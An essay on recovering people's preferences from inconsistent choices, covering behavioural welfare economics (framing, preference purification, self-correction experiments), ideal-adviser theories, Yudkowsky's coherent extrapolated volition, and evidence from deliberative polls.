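Economists have tried to recover preferences from inconsistent choices while assuming as little as possible about human error. The most cautious approach is to trust only the choices a person never reverses.

### Choices that a person never reverses

In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) describes a rule that the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2007 and 2009. Under this rule, economists first discard choices that are clearly mistakes, then count x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If she takes x in some circumstances and y in others, it is indeterminate which is better for her, and Bernheim and Rangel think economists should accept that. If all her choices are consistent, the rule gives the same ranking as inferring her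 preferences directly from her choices.

A single reversal leaves two options unranked, and most people eventually reverse. Boerstler and colleagues found 86% stability on controversial pairs of kidney patients. At that rate, the chance that someone makes her usual choice in all of 20 independent answers is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. Even at 99%, the rate for the easy pairs, the chance is only 82%, so the rule would leave nearly one easy pair in five unranked, although almost everyone agrees about them. An economist could discard the unusual answers as slips, but if he does so only because they are rare, he is treating whichever answer the person gave most often as her preference.

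The rule also leaves gaps when people answer each version of a question consistently. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses a 1990 experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Their median valuation of the mug was $3.12. Other students first received the mug as a gift and then said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Their median valuation was $7.12. Both groups faced the same options, because every student would leave with either the mug or the money.

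A student might give both of these answers. Bernheim and Rangel's rule then ranks the mug above $3 and below $8, but it can't rank it against $4, $5, $6 or $7, the prices at which she might want advice. An economist could rank the mug against more of these amounts by discarding one of her two valuations as a mistake, but he would need a reason to think that owning the mug distorts her judgement more than not owning it does.

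### People who choose against the frame

The rule is also hard to apply because researchers usually see each person choose only once, so they can't tell whose choices would reverse. *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) develops a method for this kind of data. It defines a frame as a feature of the situation that influences people's choices without affecting their preferences, such as which box on a form is already ticked.

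Suppose the city sends its residents an online form with one of the two boxes already ticked, chosen at random for each resident. When "rehabilitation" is pre-ticked, 80% of residents choose rehabilitation. When "longer sentences" is pre-ticked, 30% do. These 30% moved the tick, so they would presumably have chosen rehabilitation on the other form too. By the same reasoning, the 20% who moved the tick to "longer sentences" would have chosen longer sentences on either form. The remaining 50% keep whichever box is pre-ticked. Among the half who choose consistently, 60% prefer rehabilitation.

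In general, if a share a of people choose x when the frame favours x, and a share b choose x when it favours y, then:

share preferring x among consistent choosers = b / (b + 1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, this is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. If the city averaged the results of the two forms instead, it would get 55%, because the people who follow the tick split evenly and pull the average towards 50%. Goldin and Reck point out in their 2018 working paper that this difference could decide a referendum that needs a supermajority.

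The formula depends on four assumptions:

- The frame does not change what people prefer. If people choose hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, the season is not a frame, because it affects which one they want.
- The people who see each frame are alike, which random assignment ensures on average.
- People who would choose the same option in both frames prefer that option.
- Nobody does the opposite of what the frame encourages.

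The last assumption could easily be a little wrong. Perhaps 10% of residents resent the city's suggestion and always move the tick. The same survey results would then mean that 20% of residents always choose rehabilitation, 10% always choose longer sentences, and 60% follow the tick. The share of consistent choosers who prefer rehabilitation would be 67%, not 60%. Residents who always move the tick pull the formula's answer towards 50%, so when the formula gives 60%, the true share is at least 60%.

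A mistake that people make in both frames is more damaging. Ben, who wrongly believes that rehabilitation raises reoffending, would choose longer sentences on either form. The formula would count him among the people whose choices reveal what they prefer, because it corrects only for the influence of the ticked box.

### What the other half want

Even if all four assumptions hold, the city has learned the preferences of only half its residents. The share of all residents who prefer rehabilitation could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on what the people who follow the tick prefer. An economist who thinks these people have no real preference can stop at 60%, the share among consistent choosers, but anyone else has to ask whether the two groups are alike.

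Residents who choose consistently may well have different preferences from those who don't. Education might make residents both more likely to notice the ticked box and more likely to favour rehabilitation. Consistency could also depend on how much people care. If residents who want longer sentences feel more strongly than those who want rehabilitation, they will move the tick more often and be overrepresented among the consistent choosers.

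Goldin and Reck suggest changing how easily the frame influences people and watching who starts to choose consistently. For instance, the city could add a reminder to check the ticked box to half of the forms, again at random. Suppose that with the reminder, 65% choose rehabilitation when that box is ticked and 40% when the other one is:

| | Always rehabilitation | Always longer sentences | Follow the tick |
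|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| With the reminder | 40% | 35% | 25% |

The reminder turns 25% of residents into consistent choosers. Ten of those 25 points go to rehabilitation and 15 to longer sentences, so only 40% of these people prefer rehabilitation. If the people who still follow the tick are split the same way, 50% of all residents prefer rehabilitation, not 60%. This estimate assumes that the reminder affects only people's attention. If some residents have no settled preference and construct one when the reminder makes them stop and think, the city has helped to create the preferences it is measuring.

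Goldin and Reck tried out their method on a large American company that changed how new employees joined its pension plan. Before April 1998 employees had to sign up, and 49.1% of them did. Afterwards the company enrolled them unless they opted out, and 85.9% took part. The formula implies that 63.2% of employees would have made the same choice under either policy, and that 77.7% of this group preferred to join. The estimates for the rest depend heavily on what one assumes about them:

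| Assumption about employees who followed the default | Share of them who prefer to join | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0–100% | 49–86% |
| same preferences as consistent employees | 78% | 78% |
| same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
| the choice mattered less to them | 56% | 69% |

The simplest assumption, that both groups have the same preferences, looks wrong. In demographic groups where more employees were consistent, a larger share of the consistent ones preferred to join. Choosing between the last two rows is harder, because the company's records do not show why anyone followed the default. Most of the employees probably did prefer to join, but even that is not certain. Some of those who never joined may have cared too much about this month's pay, a mistake they would make under either policy.

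### Letting people correct themselves

When people are inconsistent, researchers can show them the inconsistency and let them fix it instead of estimating what they want. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this with students who had priced one bet higher but chosen the other, though their experimenter argued with them. In the experiment in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), nobody argued with the participants, and they could earn real money from every decision.

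Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, first saw abstract rules for choosing between lotteries, with coloured circles standing for the lotteries. One rule was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether they wanted it to make a choice for them or would rather choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, many taken from earlier studies in which people broke the rules. Finally, they saw each rule they had accepted next to their choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

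Participants accepted each of the six main rules about 85% of the time, but wanting to follow a rule did not help them to follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it in 30% of cases and those who had not broke it in 24%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they saw the 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict alone in 37%. The results varied widely by rule:

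| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the question comes up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| If two lotteries share a part, replacing that part in both does not change your choice | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change your choice | 34% | 16% | 47% |
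| Pick the lottery with the better chance of beating any given sum | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the changed choices as mistakes that participants recognised. But leaving a conflict alone doesn't show that someone meant what they chose. The last rule in the table was the most popular of the six, with 90% accepting it, and anyone who breaks it has chosen a lottery that is worse whatever their attitude to risk. Participants still left about half of the conflicts with this rule unresolved. Some may not have understood the conflict, and others may have been tired. Participants left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise for a given rule and 40% at their last, although that difference could be due to chance.

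People might also change their choices because they think the experimenters want them to. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule, such as one that picks C over A for someone who chose A over B and B over C. Participants accepted these absurd rules only about 10% of the time. But when those who had accepted one broke it and then resolved the conflict, they changed their choices to fit the rule 36% of the time, compared with 79% for the sensible rules. So participants distinguished between good and bad rules, but some seem willing to follow almost any rule they are shown.

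A follow-up with 500 people online was less encouraging. It tested only independence, the rule about mixing two lotteries with a third. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in another 31%, though they were still more likely to accept independence than its opposite in the first place, by 75% to 25%. Those who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it. Those who scored above average did each about equally often. It is hard to argue from these results that people who break independence are making a mistake by their own standards.

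Few experiments have tested whether people break such rules by mistake or on purpose. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that the two main approaches both involve some "education" or "preaching". Researchers can hardly avoid this, since people can't say whether they want to follow a rule until someone has explained it.

Self-correction has a further limit, which the Allais paradox shows well. Infante and colleagues describe this version:

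| | Cautious option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $500,000 | 10% chance of $2,500,000 |

Many people take the cautious option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that pays $500,000 under both options in the first and nothing under both options in the second. Under the independence rule, this shared part should not matter, so a person should be cautious both times or risky both times. The rule doesn't determine which, so two people could both accept it, both decide that they had made a mistake, and end up with opposite choices.

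### A rational agent in a psychological shell

Many behavioural economists have tried to decide such cases by working out what a person would have chosen if her reasoning had not gone wrong. The philosopher Daniel Hausman called this preference purification in 2012. In one method, which Bleichrodt and colleagues published in 2001, the economist uses prospect theory to describe how a person values gambles, then removes the parts he regards as biases, such as aversion to losses and overweighting of small chances. If a client pays $5 for a 1% chance of $100, the economist might conclude that she treats 1% as if it were 5%, and that her purified price is $1. This assumes that she does not enjoy long shots for their own sake.

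Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized a looser version of the idea in their book *Nudge* (2008). They imagine a cafeteria director whose customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. She has to put something at the front, so they argue that she should arrange the food to make customers better off, as judged by the customers themselves. Thaler and Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

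Infante and colleagues object that this treats a human being as a rational agent who knows what it wants but is trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. They argue that purification makes sense only if everyone has a hidden capacity to form consistent preferences whenever nothing interferes, and that economists have assumed this capacity without evidence. They don't claim that economists literally believe in an inner agent.

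In one of their examples, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. This was true whatever time of day the snack would arrive. The time of the choice is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so the workers' choices seem inconsistent. But that doesn't show whether they should have chosen the Mars bar or something healthier.

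Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. If two companies supply the same electricity and a household picks the more expensive one, we can safely say it would prefer to pay less. We can rank the two tariffs by price without knowing anything about the household's state of mind. There is no similar ranking of apples and Mars bars to check the workers' choices against.

### Joe in the cafeteria and Joe at the mirror

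Hausman agrees that there is no inner agent, but replied that purification does not need one, because we can sometimes tell what a person would prefer without it. Suppose Joe, a cafeteria customer, generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. According to Hausman, these facts are enough to conclude that Joe's purified preference is for fruit over cake.

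Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered by adding to the story. Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too strict with themselves. When he is hungry and the cake is in front of him, he weighs these things and decides on cake. When he sees his waistline in the mirror, he weighs them again and regrets his choice. But he might also have felt regret if he had brought too little money for the cake and had to eat fruit. To say that Joe really prefers fruit, we have to decide that he reasons correctly at the mirror and wrongly in the cafeteria. We could ask Joe which judgment represents him better, but his answer may depend on where he is when we ask.

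Hausman also suggested finding people's preferences with experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues doubt that we can recognise an unbiased experiment. They point to preference reversals, where neither choosing between bets nor pricing them is obviously the biased method.

Infante and colleagues also make the more basic criticism that economists who call one of Joe's choices an error have not provided the account of correct reasoning they need. Psychology doesn't supply one. Psychologists can explain Joe's choice by what he was paying attention to, and adding that his attention was in the right or wrong place doesn't improve the explanation. Even if economists did provide an account, correct reasoning might not settle whether Joe should eat cake or fruit.

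Hausman has a stronger case if Joe regrets the cake on the bus, at work and the next morning, but never regrets the fruit. Most people would then conclude that the cake was a mistake. This assumes that a judgement Joe makes in many situations deserves more weight than one he makes only when he is hungry. That assumption seems reasonable for cake, but it is less obvious for a man who is cautious for most of the year but spontaneous on holiday, and who thinks he is most himself on holiday.

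### Preferences that would fit together

A later defence of purification avoids relying on the inner agent by redefining purified preferences. It uses structural rationality, an idea the philosopher John Broome did much to develop, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she arrived at them. For example, if you intend to buy an apple, and believe that this requires a trip to the market and that the trip is up to you, you should intend to go to the market. On this account, purified preferences are those a person would have if all her attitudes fitted together in this way, so nobody has to find a process in her head that produces them.

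This answers the charge that purification relies on bad psychology, but it makes it harder to say what a person's purified preferences are. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. She can make her preferences consistent by reversing any one of the three, and which one she reverses determines her favourite fruit. Similarly, if Joe has resolved to eat healthily and is about to buy a cake, he can either put the cake back or decide that the resolution doesn't apply today. Either choice would make his attitudes fit together, so the requirement that they do so doesn't determine which he should give up.

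The defence acknowledges difficulties that would not arise if people had a real inner agent. It suggests that purified preferences might be evidence of what is good for people, without being what makes it good. That lowers the standard, because evidence can be useful even if it is incomplete. For example, if most ways of making a patient's preferences consistent favour an operation but one does not, a doctor who knows this still has some evidence that the operation would be good for the patient.

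Economists may still have no general method for purifying preferences. In *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022) compare the principles that economists use to infer what is good for people from what they choose. One, normative context-independence, is that a person's true preferences do not vary with the context. Another, the traditional principle of consumer sovereignty, is that consumers are the best judges of their own interests. Joe's case makes it hard to hold both, because he chooses differently at the mirror and at the counter. Either what is good for him changes as he walks between them, which contradicts context-independence, or he is wrong in at least one of those places, which contradicts consumer sovereignty.

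Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that purification depends on the principle that true preferences do not vary with context. But the main reason to believe this would be that people's behaviour does not vary with context, and economists turn to purification when it does. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev present their argument as an impossibility result, but they conclude only that a general method might be impossible. Methods could still work in particular cases, such as the electricity tariffs.

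Like Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and reward functions, the argument implies that an economist has to bring in some value judgement from outside the data. *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2025) is aptly subtitled "how values matter".

### Opportunities instead of preferences

Robert Sugden, one of the critics of purification, thinks economists should stop trying to work out which option is best for a person. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people. Under his Opportunity Criterion, as Thoma explains it, a person is better off whenever she can choose from everything she could before and something else as well. If the cafeteria adds fruit to a counter that had only cake, Joe has gained even if he never takes the fruit, so the director does not need to know what Joe really prefers. Sugden wants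 economists to address their advice to citizens, who can each see that more opportunity is in their interest, rather than to a benevolent planner.

Sugden's criterion avoids the problem of inconsistent choices, but it leaves many decisions unsettled. If the director replaces the cake with fruit, Joe loses one option and gains another, so neither counter offers everything the other does. If she only moves the fruit to the front, his options are the same as before, so the criterion can't be used to judge whether she has helped him. It also conflicts with what some people want. The woman who takes a longer route home to avoid the doughnut shop would be glad if the shop closed, but the criterion would count the closure as a loss to her.

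Thoma does not think the failure of purification forces economists to go this far. She distinguishes two things economists might mean by a person's hidden preferences. They might mean preferences the person actually has but fails to act on. Every inconsistent choice would then be a case of weak will, which is implausible for someone who gives the usual answers to the Allais gambles. Or they might mean preferences the person would have in better circumstances, but these may have little to do with what she wants now. In Thoma's example, someone who knew all publicly available information would no longer want to read and learn. It would be absurd to conclude that reading is of no use to someone who still lacks that information.

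Thoma's solution is to stop treating preferences as the foundation. People form preferences between options by reasoning from more basic attitudes, such as caring about their health or about victims of crime. A choice is a mistake if, judged by those attitudes, the reasoning behind it went wrong. This is close to the distinction between instrumental and final values, and in 2016 Bernheim himself distinguished judgements about means from those about ends.

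Thoma argues that, on this understanding, Bernheim and Rangel's rule survives Sugden's criticism. Sugden grouped it with purification because it also looks for a ranking that doesn't depend on context, though one with gaps. But the rule doesn't require an inner agent who could fill those gaps. Economists using it discard the choices that fail by the person's own standards and leave the remaining conflicts unresolved.

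This rule gives sensible answers in the easier cases. Ben's choice of longer sentences is a mistake about means, and so is the household's choice of the more expensive electricity. Joe is different, because his decisions depend on how much weight he gives to health and pleasure. He has made no obvious error in either place, so the rule doesn't rank cake and fruit for him. The cafeteria director still has to put one of them at the front, and she may have good reasons to choose the fruit, such as her customers' health. But she can't justify it by saying that Joe really prefers fruit.

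## What a person would want if informed and thinking clearly

If removing errors doesn't settle whether Joe wants cake or fruit, some philosophers would ask what he would want if he knew everything relevant and thought clearly. On this view, his true values are the ones he would have then, called his idealised values, and they may differ from anything he wants now. Idealisation can go further than preference purification, because someone who learned more might come to care about new things for their own sake.

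### Correcting the person or consulting an adviser

Harsanyi's version changes people the least. His pneumonia patient needs only the right facts and careful reasoning to prefer medicine A. In a 1977 paper, Harsanyi also required the person to be in a state of mind suited to rational choice. When he considered what society should do, rather than what is in one person's interests, he excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy or malice, however well informed.

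In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the relevant facts while nobody praises, rewards or shames her for what she feels. A man who was bitten by a dog as a child might lose his fear of dogs if he kept recalling how rarely they bite. But facts can also remove desires that seem sensible. Allan Gibbard objected that someone who dwelt vividly on other people's innards might no longer be able to enjoy dinner in company. David Velleman pointed out that the same facts can be presented in words, pictures or diagrams, and that each might leave a person with different desires.

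A person who knew everything might also want things that make no sense for her actual self. Thoma's reader, for example, would lose interest in books. In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want. He imagined Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus, who knows all about Lonnie's body and reasons without error, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Similarly, the all-knowing reader could still want her actual self to go to a library. Philosophers call theories of this kind ideal-adviser theories.

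David Lewis's 1989 account of value relies on imagination more than information. He thought that to value something is to want to want it, so an addict who hates his craving wants the drug but doesn't value it. He held that something is a value if we would value it after the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, which means picturing thoroughly what it would be like. He accepted that different people might end up valuing different things.

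These theories can have different implications for Joe. He might still want cake no matter how many facts about sugar he vividly considered, which would make his desire rational by Brandt's test. But an informed Joe might want his actual self to prefer fruit when choosing at the counter, and on Railton's theory that would count in favor of fruit. On Lewis's theory, the answer depends on whether Joe would want to want cake after imagining both ways of living.

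### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004), who writes about AI safety, extended the idea from one person to humanity as a whole while looking for a good aim to give an extremely powerful AI. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky says Fred has decided on A but his volition is for B.

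Yudkowsky then asks what code Fred would want such an AI to have if Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers. Fred would need years of education to answer, and several versions of him who went through it would probably write different programs. He wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of them.

Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong when extrapolating a person's wishes. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wishes are. Muddle is how much they contradict each other, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. The diamond is a short-distance case, because Fred would agree at once. Fred's decision to kill a man named Steve is a medium-distance case. Fred says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred of Steve. He also believes that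 hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. At long distance, today's Fred would find the result incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky doesn't want people to extrapolate each other's wishes more than a short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer, because humans extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering for other people's own good.

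Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer. An AI following it would act only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agreed, and would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks the AI probably shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would ask its programmers or shut down.

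The hard part is specifying how to turn a description of Fred's brain into Fred's volition. Yudkowsky describes the procedure as doing "something complicated", and jokes that one could give the same name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. We would reject that process, but choosing among more sensible ones is harder.

### Lives that one adviser cannot compare

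An ideal adviser has to know what different lives are like, and for some lives this seems to require having lived them. In 1994 David Sobel argued that no single person could do this for every life. An Amish farmer's experience of his life depends partly on never having known the alternatives, so an adviser who has lived in a modern city can't have that experience.

Perhaps the adviser could live each life in turn, lose her memory after each one, and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel doubted that anyone could take in so many remembered lives at once and still judge well between them. In a related objection, Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that how a life strikes us depends on our character. An adviser who remembers a soldier's life and a monk's must look back on both with some particular character, so she has no neutral point of view from which to compare them.

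Most decisions don't require the adviser to compare every possible life. To advise Joe about lunch, she needs to know what it is like to eat cake, to go without it, and perhaps to have diabetes. She can also rely on what others tell her, as people do when they choose a career. This is a reasonable defence of asking an informed adviser, but it means her view no longer settles the matter, because she could be wrong if she has heard only some of the reports.

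Rosati also asked why anyone should accept the authority of a person so changed by what she has learned. The adviser might share Joe's memories but few of his concerns. Sobel suggested that the adviser might even pity him. Some people think they would rather die than live with severe brain damage, and an adviser with vastly greater abilities might feel that way about having to live as Joe.

Railton can answer that the adviser is supposed to want what is best for Joe in Joe's situation, not to say what she would enjoy. But this requires her to care about Joe, and knowing all the facts does not guarantee that. Rosati proposed instead that an adviser's conditions should count only if the person being advised, thinking carefully in ordinary circumstances, would accept them as giving the adviser authority. This seems a natural way to choose an adviser, though people sometimes choose badly. For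 example, a member of a sect may accept only its leader's version of clear thinking.

We could try to overrule a person by asking which conditions she would choose if she were idealised, but to answer that we already need to know how to idealise her. Her approval of the process afterwards isn't enough either, because a victim of successful brainwashing is also glad that it happened.

A more cautious approach is to change the person in small steps and get her approval before each one. She might agree to read a book, and later to spend a month abroad. A stranger never makes the decisions for her. But enough steps could still lead her to values that horrify her now, just as Yudkowsky's medium distances can add up to a long one.

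### Why better conditions should count

In 2005 David Enoch asked why these theories idealise people at all. We trust someone with a working watch about the time over someone guessing in the dark, because the time doesn't depend on what anyone thinks and the watch helps people get it right. But if a person's idealised wants are what make things valuable for her, her idealised self has no independent fact to get right. Why, then, should we listen to her when she is calm and informed instead of when she is drunk? Enoch suspected that philosophers add these conditions mainly to avoid conclusions they don't like.

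One reply draws on the example of Fred's boxes. Fred asks for box A only because he wants the diamond, so better information helps him get what he already wants. Sobel defended idealisation in a similar way in 2009, arguing that someone who prefers an option without knowing what it is like has not really formed a view of it, and that information lets her form one.

Asking what a person would want if informed and thinking clearly works well for Ben, who wants fewer crimes and has the wrong figure for reoffending. It works less well for Dora, who thinks offenders deserve long sentences whatever the effects. Suppose she spends a year working in a prison and stops believing this. She has not found a better way to get something she already wanted. Either the year taught her something about what offenders deserve, in which case there was a fact to discover and Enoch is right, or it changed her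 values without teaching her any such fact.

Dora might say that she has always trusted informed judgements more than uninformed ones. The standard is then her own, and it gives her a reason to prefer her later view without relying on any independent fact. But her trust in knowledge is only one of her attitudes. She may be just as attached to the belief that the guilty deserve to suffer, and she would have to decide which to give up.

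### Reflecting in a different order

Even people who want to be guided by full information may find that it can lead them to different views. Suppose the resident knows all the figures about reoffending, so nothing she sees will change her beliefs about what works. She starts at 50 on the sentencing scale, where 100 means all the money goes to rehabilitation. She spends one day with burglary victims, which pulls her towards 20, and another at a rehabilitation programme, which pulls her towards 80. The first visit moves her halfway. By the second she has a view to defend, so it moves her only a quarter of the way. She ends at about 46 if she meets the victims first, and at about 54 if she visits the programme first.

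If she meets the victims first, she goes from 50 to 35 and then to about 46, and chooses longer sentences. If she visits the programme first, she goes from 50 to 65 and then to about 54, and chooses rehabilitation. The result also depends on how strongly the second visit moves her:

| How far each visit moves her | Victims first | Programme first |
|---|---|---|
| half the way, then a quarter | 46 | 54 |
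| half the way both times | 58 | 43 |
| half the way, then a third | 50 | 50 |

She ends with the same facts and the same two experiences in either order, so full information doesn't determine whether 46 or 54 is her true position. Repeating the visits may not help. If every visit moves her halfway and she keeps alternating, her position eventually swings between 40 after seeing the victims and 60 after seeing the programme.

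In the last row the order makes no difference, because her starting view and the two visits end up with equal weight. Someone estimating a reoffending rate from several sources should want this, since the true rate doesn't depend on which source she read first. It is less clear that a person's final values should work this way. A day with burglary victims might deserve more weight than an opinion she had never examined, or less if it merely upset her.

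We could also tell her about the order effect, since a fully informed person would know about it. She might then discount both visits and settle near 50. But the woman who met the victims first might say that they taught her what to look for at the programme, while the woman who visited the programme first might say the reverse. If each still defends the order of her visits after hearing about the other, we have no more reason to call one answer the true one than the other.

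A different resident might start at 70. Under the half-then-quarter rule, she ends at 54 if she meets the victims first and at 61 if she visits the programme first. Her exact position is unsettled, but she favours rehabilitation either way, so the city could say what she would want on reflection without knowing which order was right.

To use this approach, the city also has to decide which routes to include, and it would presumably exclude one that involved a cult. One possible test is whether a route could just as easily have led her to the opposite conclusion, as with the chatbots that argued for whatever position researchers gave them. But a woman who loves her home town would probably have loved another town if she had grown up there, and few people would say that her attachment is therefore a mistake.

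### Deliberative polls

The deliberative poll, invented by the political scientist James Fishkin, measures what several hundred people think after a weekend of learning about an issue, though a weekend can't make them fully informed. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together. The participants discuss the arguments in small moderated groups and agree on questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another. Then they answer the survey again in private. The groups never vote or try to reach a consensus, which reduces the pressure to go along with the majority.

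Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report on America in One Room, a poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Of the 526 registered voters who came, 523 completed it. A control group of 844 answered the same questions at about the same times, without the materials or the discussions. Participants considered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated each from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Some of the average ratings were:

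| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented immigrants must go home before applying to live in the US | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
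| Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The control group's answers changed very little. The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised at the start. The parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of these, and the change was statistically significant on 19, including the trade agreement, which both parties ended up favouring. Sometimes the parties moved closer without compromising. Both turned against the savings bond, but Democrats' support started higher and fell further.

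Among people who started at 0 or 10, the two parties moved closer on all 26 polarised proposals. Some of this was bound to happen, since people who start at 10 can't go higher and random error will bring some of them down. But the result held on all 26 when the researchers compared these participants with the control group.

Fishkin and colleagues note that when earlier polls tested the parts of the method separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This fits the weaker results from experiments that correct people's factual mistakes. Discussion apparently adds something, but that something could be better reasoning, sympathy for the other people in the room, or a wish to seem reasonable to them.

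### How long the changes lasted

Most of the changes were gone within a year. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined the answers on the polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but had risen to 4.01 by July 2020. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34. Compared with the control group, the long-term effect on policy views seems to have disappeared.

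In October 2020, 59.5% of the participants who answered intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% in the control group. The researchers think the weekend made people more politically engaged. They found that participants were following the campaign more closely and had learned more about politics in general.

The weekend probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the groups already differed before it started. The control group was about a third of a point more conservative on the 10-point scale, and had 5 percentage points more Republicans and 11 percentage points more people with no education beyond high school. Fishkin and colleagues tried to allow for this by using the control group to predict how people with given characteristics would vote. Participants with moderately liberal scores were still more likely to favour Biden than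 predicted. But people willing to spend a weekend in Dallas discussing politics may differ from others in ways that the surveys didn't measure.

The researchers argue that the return to old opinions doesn't defeat the purpose of a deliberative poll, which is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. This has some merit if idealised values are what count. By July the participants had probably forgotten much of what they had heard, and they had spent months exposed to a bitter election campaign, so they were better placed to answer in September. But the same pattern would appear if the atmosphere of the weekend had swayed them and they had thought more clearly at home. Organisers could test this by giving people the arguments on both sides again a year later, without the group. Those who had only forgotten the arguments should return to their September views.

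### How close the polls come to the ideal

Deliberative polls partly meet some of the philosophers' conditions. An advisory committee with differing views checks the briefing materials, and groups can send questions to neutral fact-checkers. Both help reduce the factual errors that concerned Harsanyi. Participants also answer privately, which partly meets Brandt's requirement that nobody reward or shame the person. But participants in Dallas spent the whole weekend with the same group of about 13 people and may have cared what those people thought of them.

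They also had little time. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, so if each of the five subjects had one group session and one session with experts, there were 15 hours for 47 proposals, or about 19 minutes each. That isn't enough time to become fully informed about the Iran nuclear agreement, for example.

Participants could probably achieve Lewis's imaginative acquaintance most easily when someone in the room could describe a life the others didn't know. Many participants knew or were related to undocumented immigrants, but no undocumented immigrants were there to speak for themselves because all the participants were registered voters.

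If a poll takes everyone through the same discussions in the same order, organisers also can't tell whether a different order would have changed people's views. They could test this by having half the groups hear the case for a proposal first and the other half hear the case against it first. If the two halves ended up with similar ratings, the result would look more like what people would want on reflection and less like an effect of the order.

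More recent polls have moved online, including a later America in One Room described in Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*. Online polls cost less because nobody has to travel or stay in a hotel, and Fishkin and colleagues say an automated moderator can now run large numbers of small video discussions. This could give participants more time for each question, but it would not make them any more like Lonnie-Plus, who reasons without error.

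### Asking and helping can change the answer

The organisers of a deliberative poll set out to inform people's opinions, but Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems influence what people want even when their designers only mean to satisfy the preferences people already have. Like a survey, a system can shape a person's preference by asking about it. If it then acts on her answer, she gains new experiences and habits, and may want something different the next time it asks.

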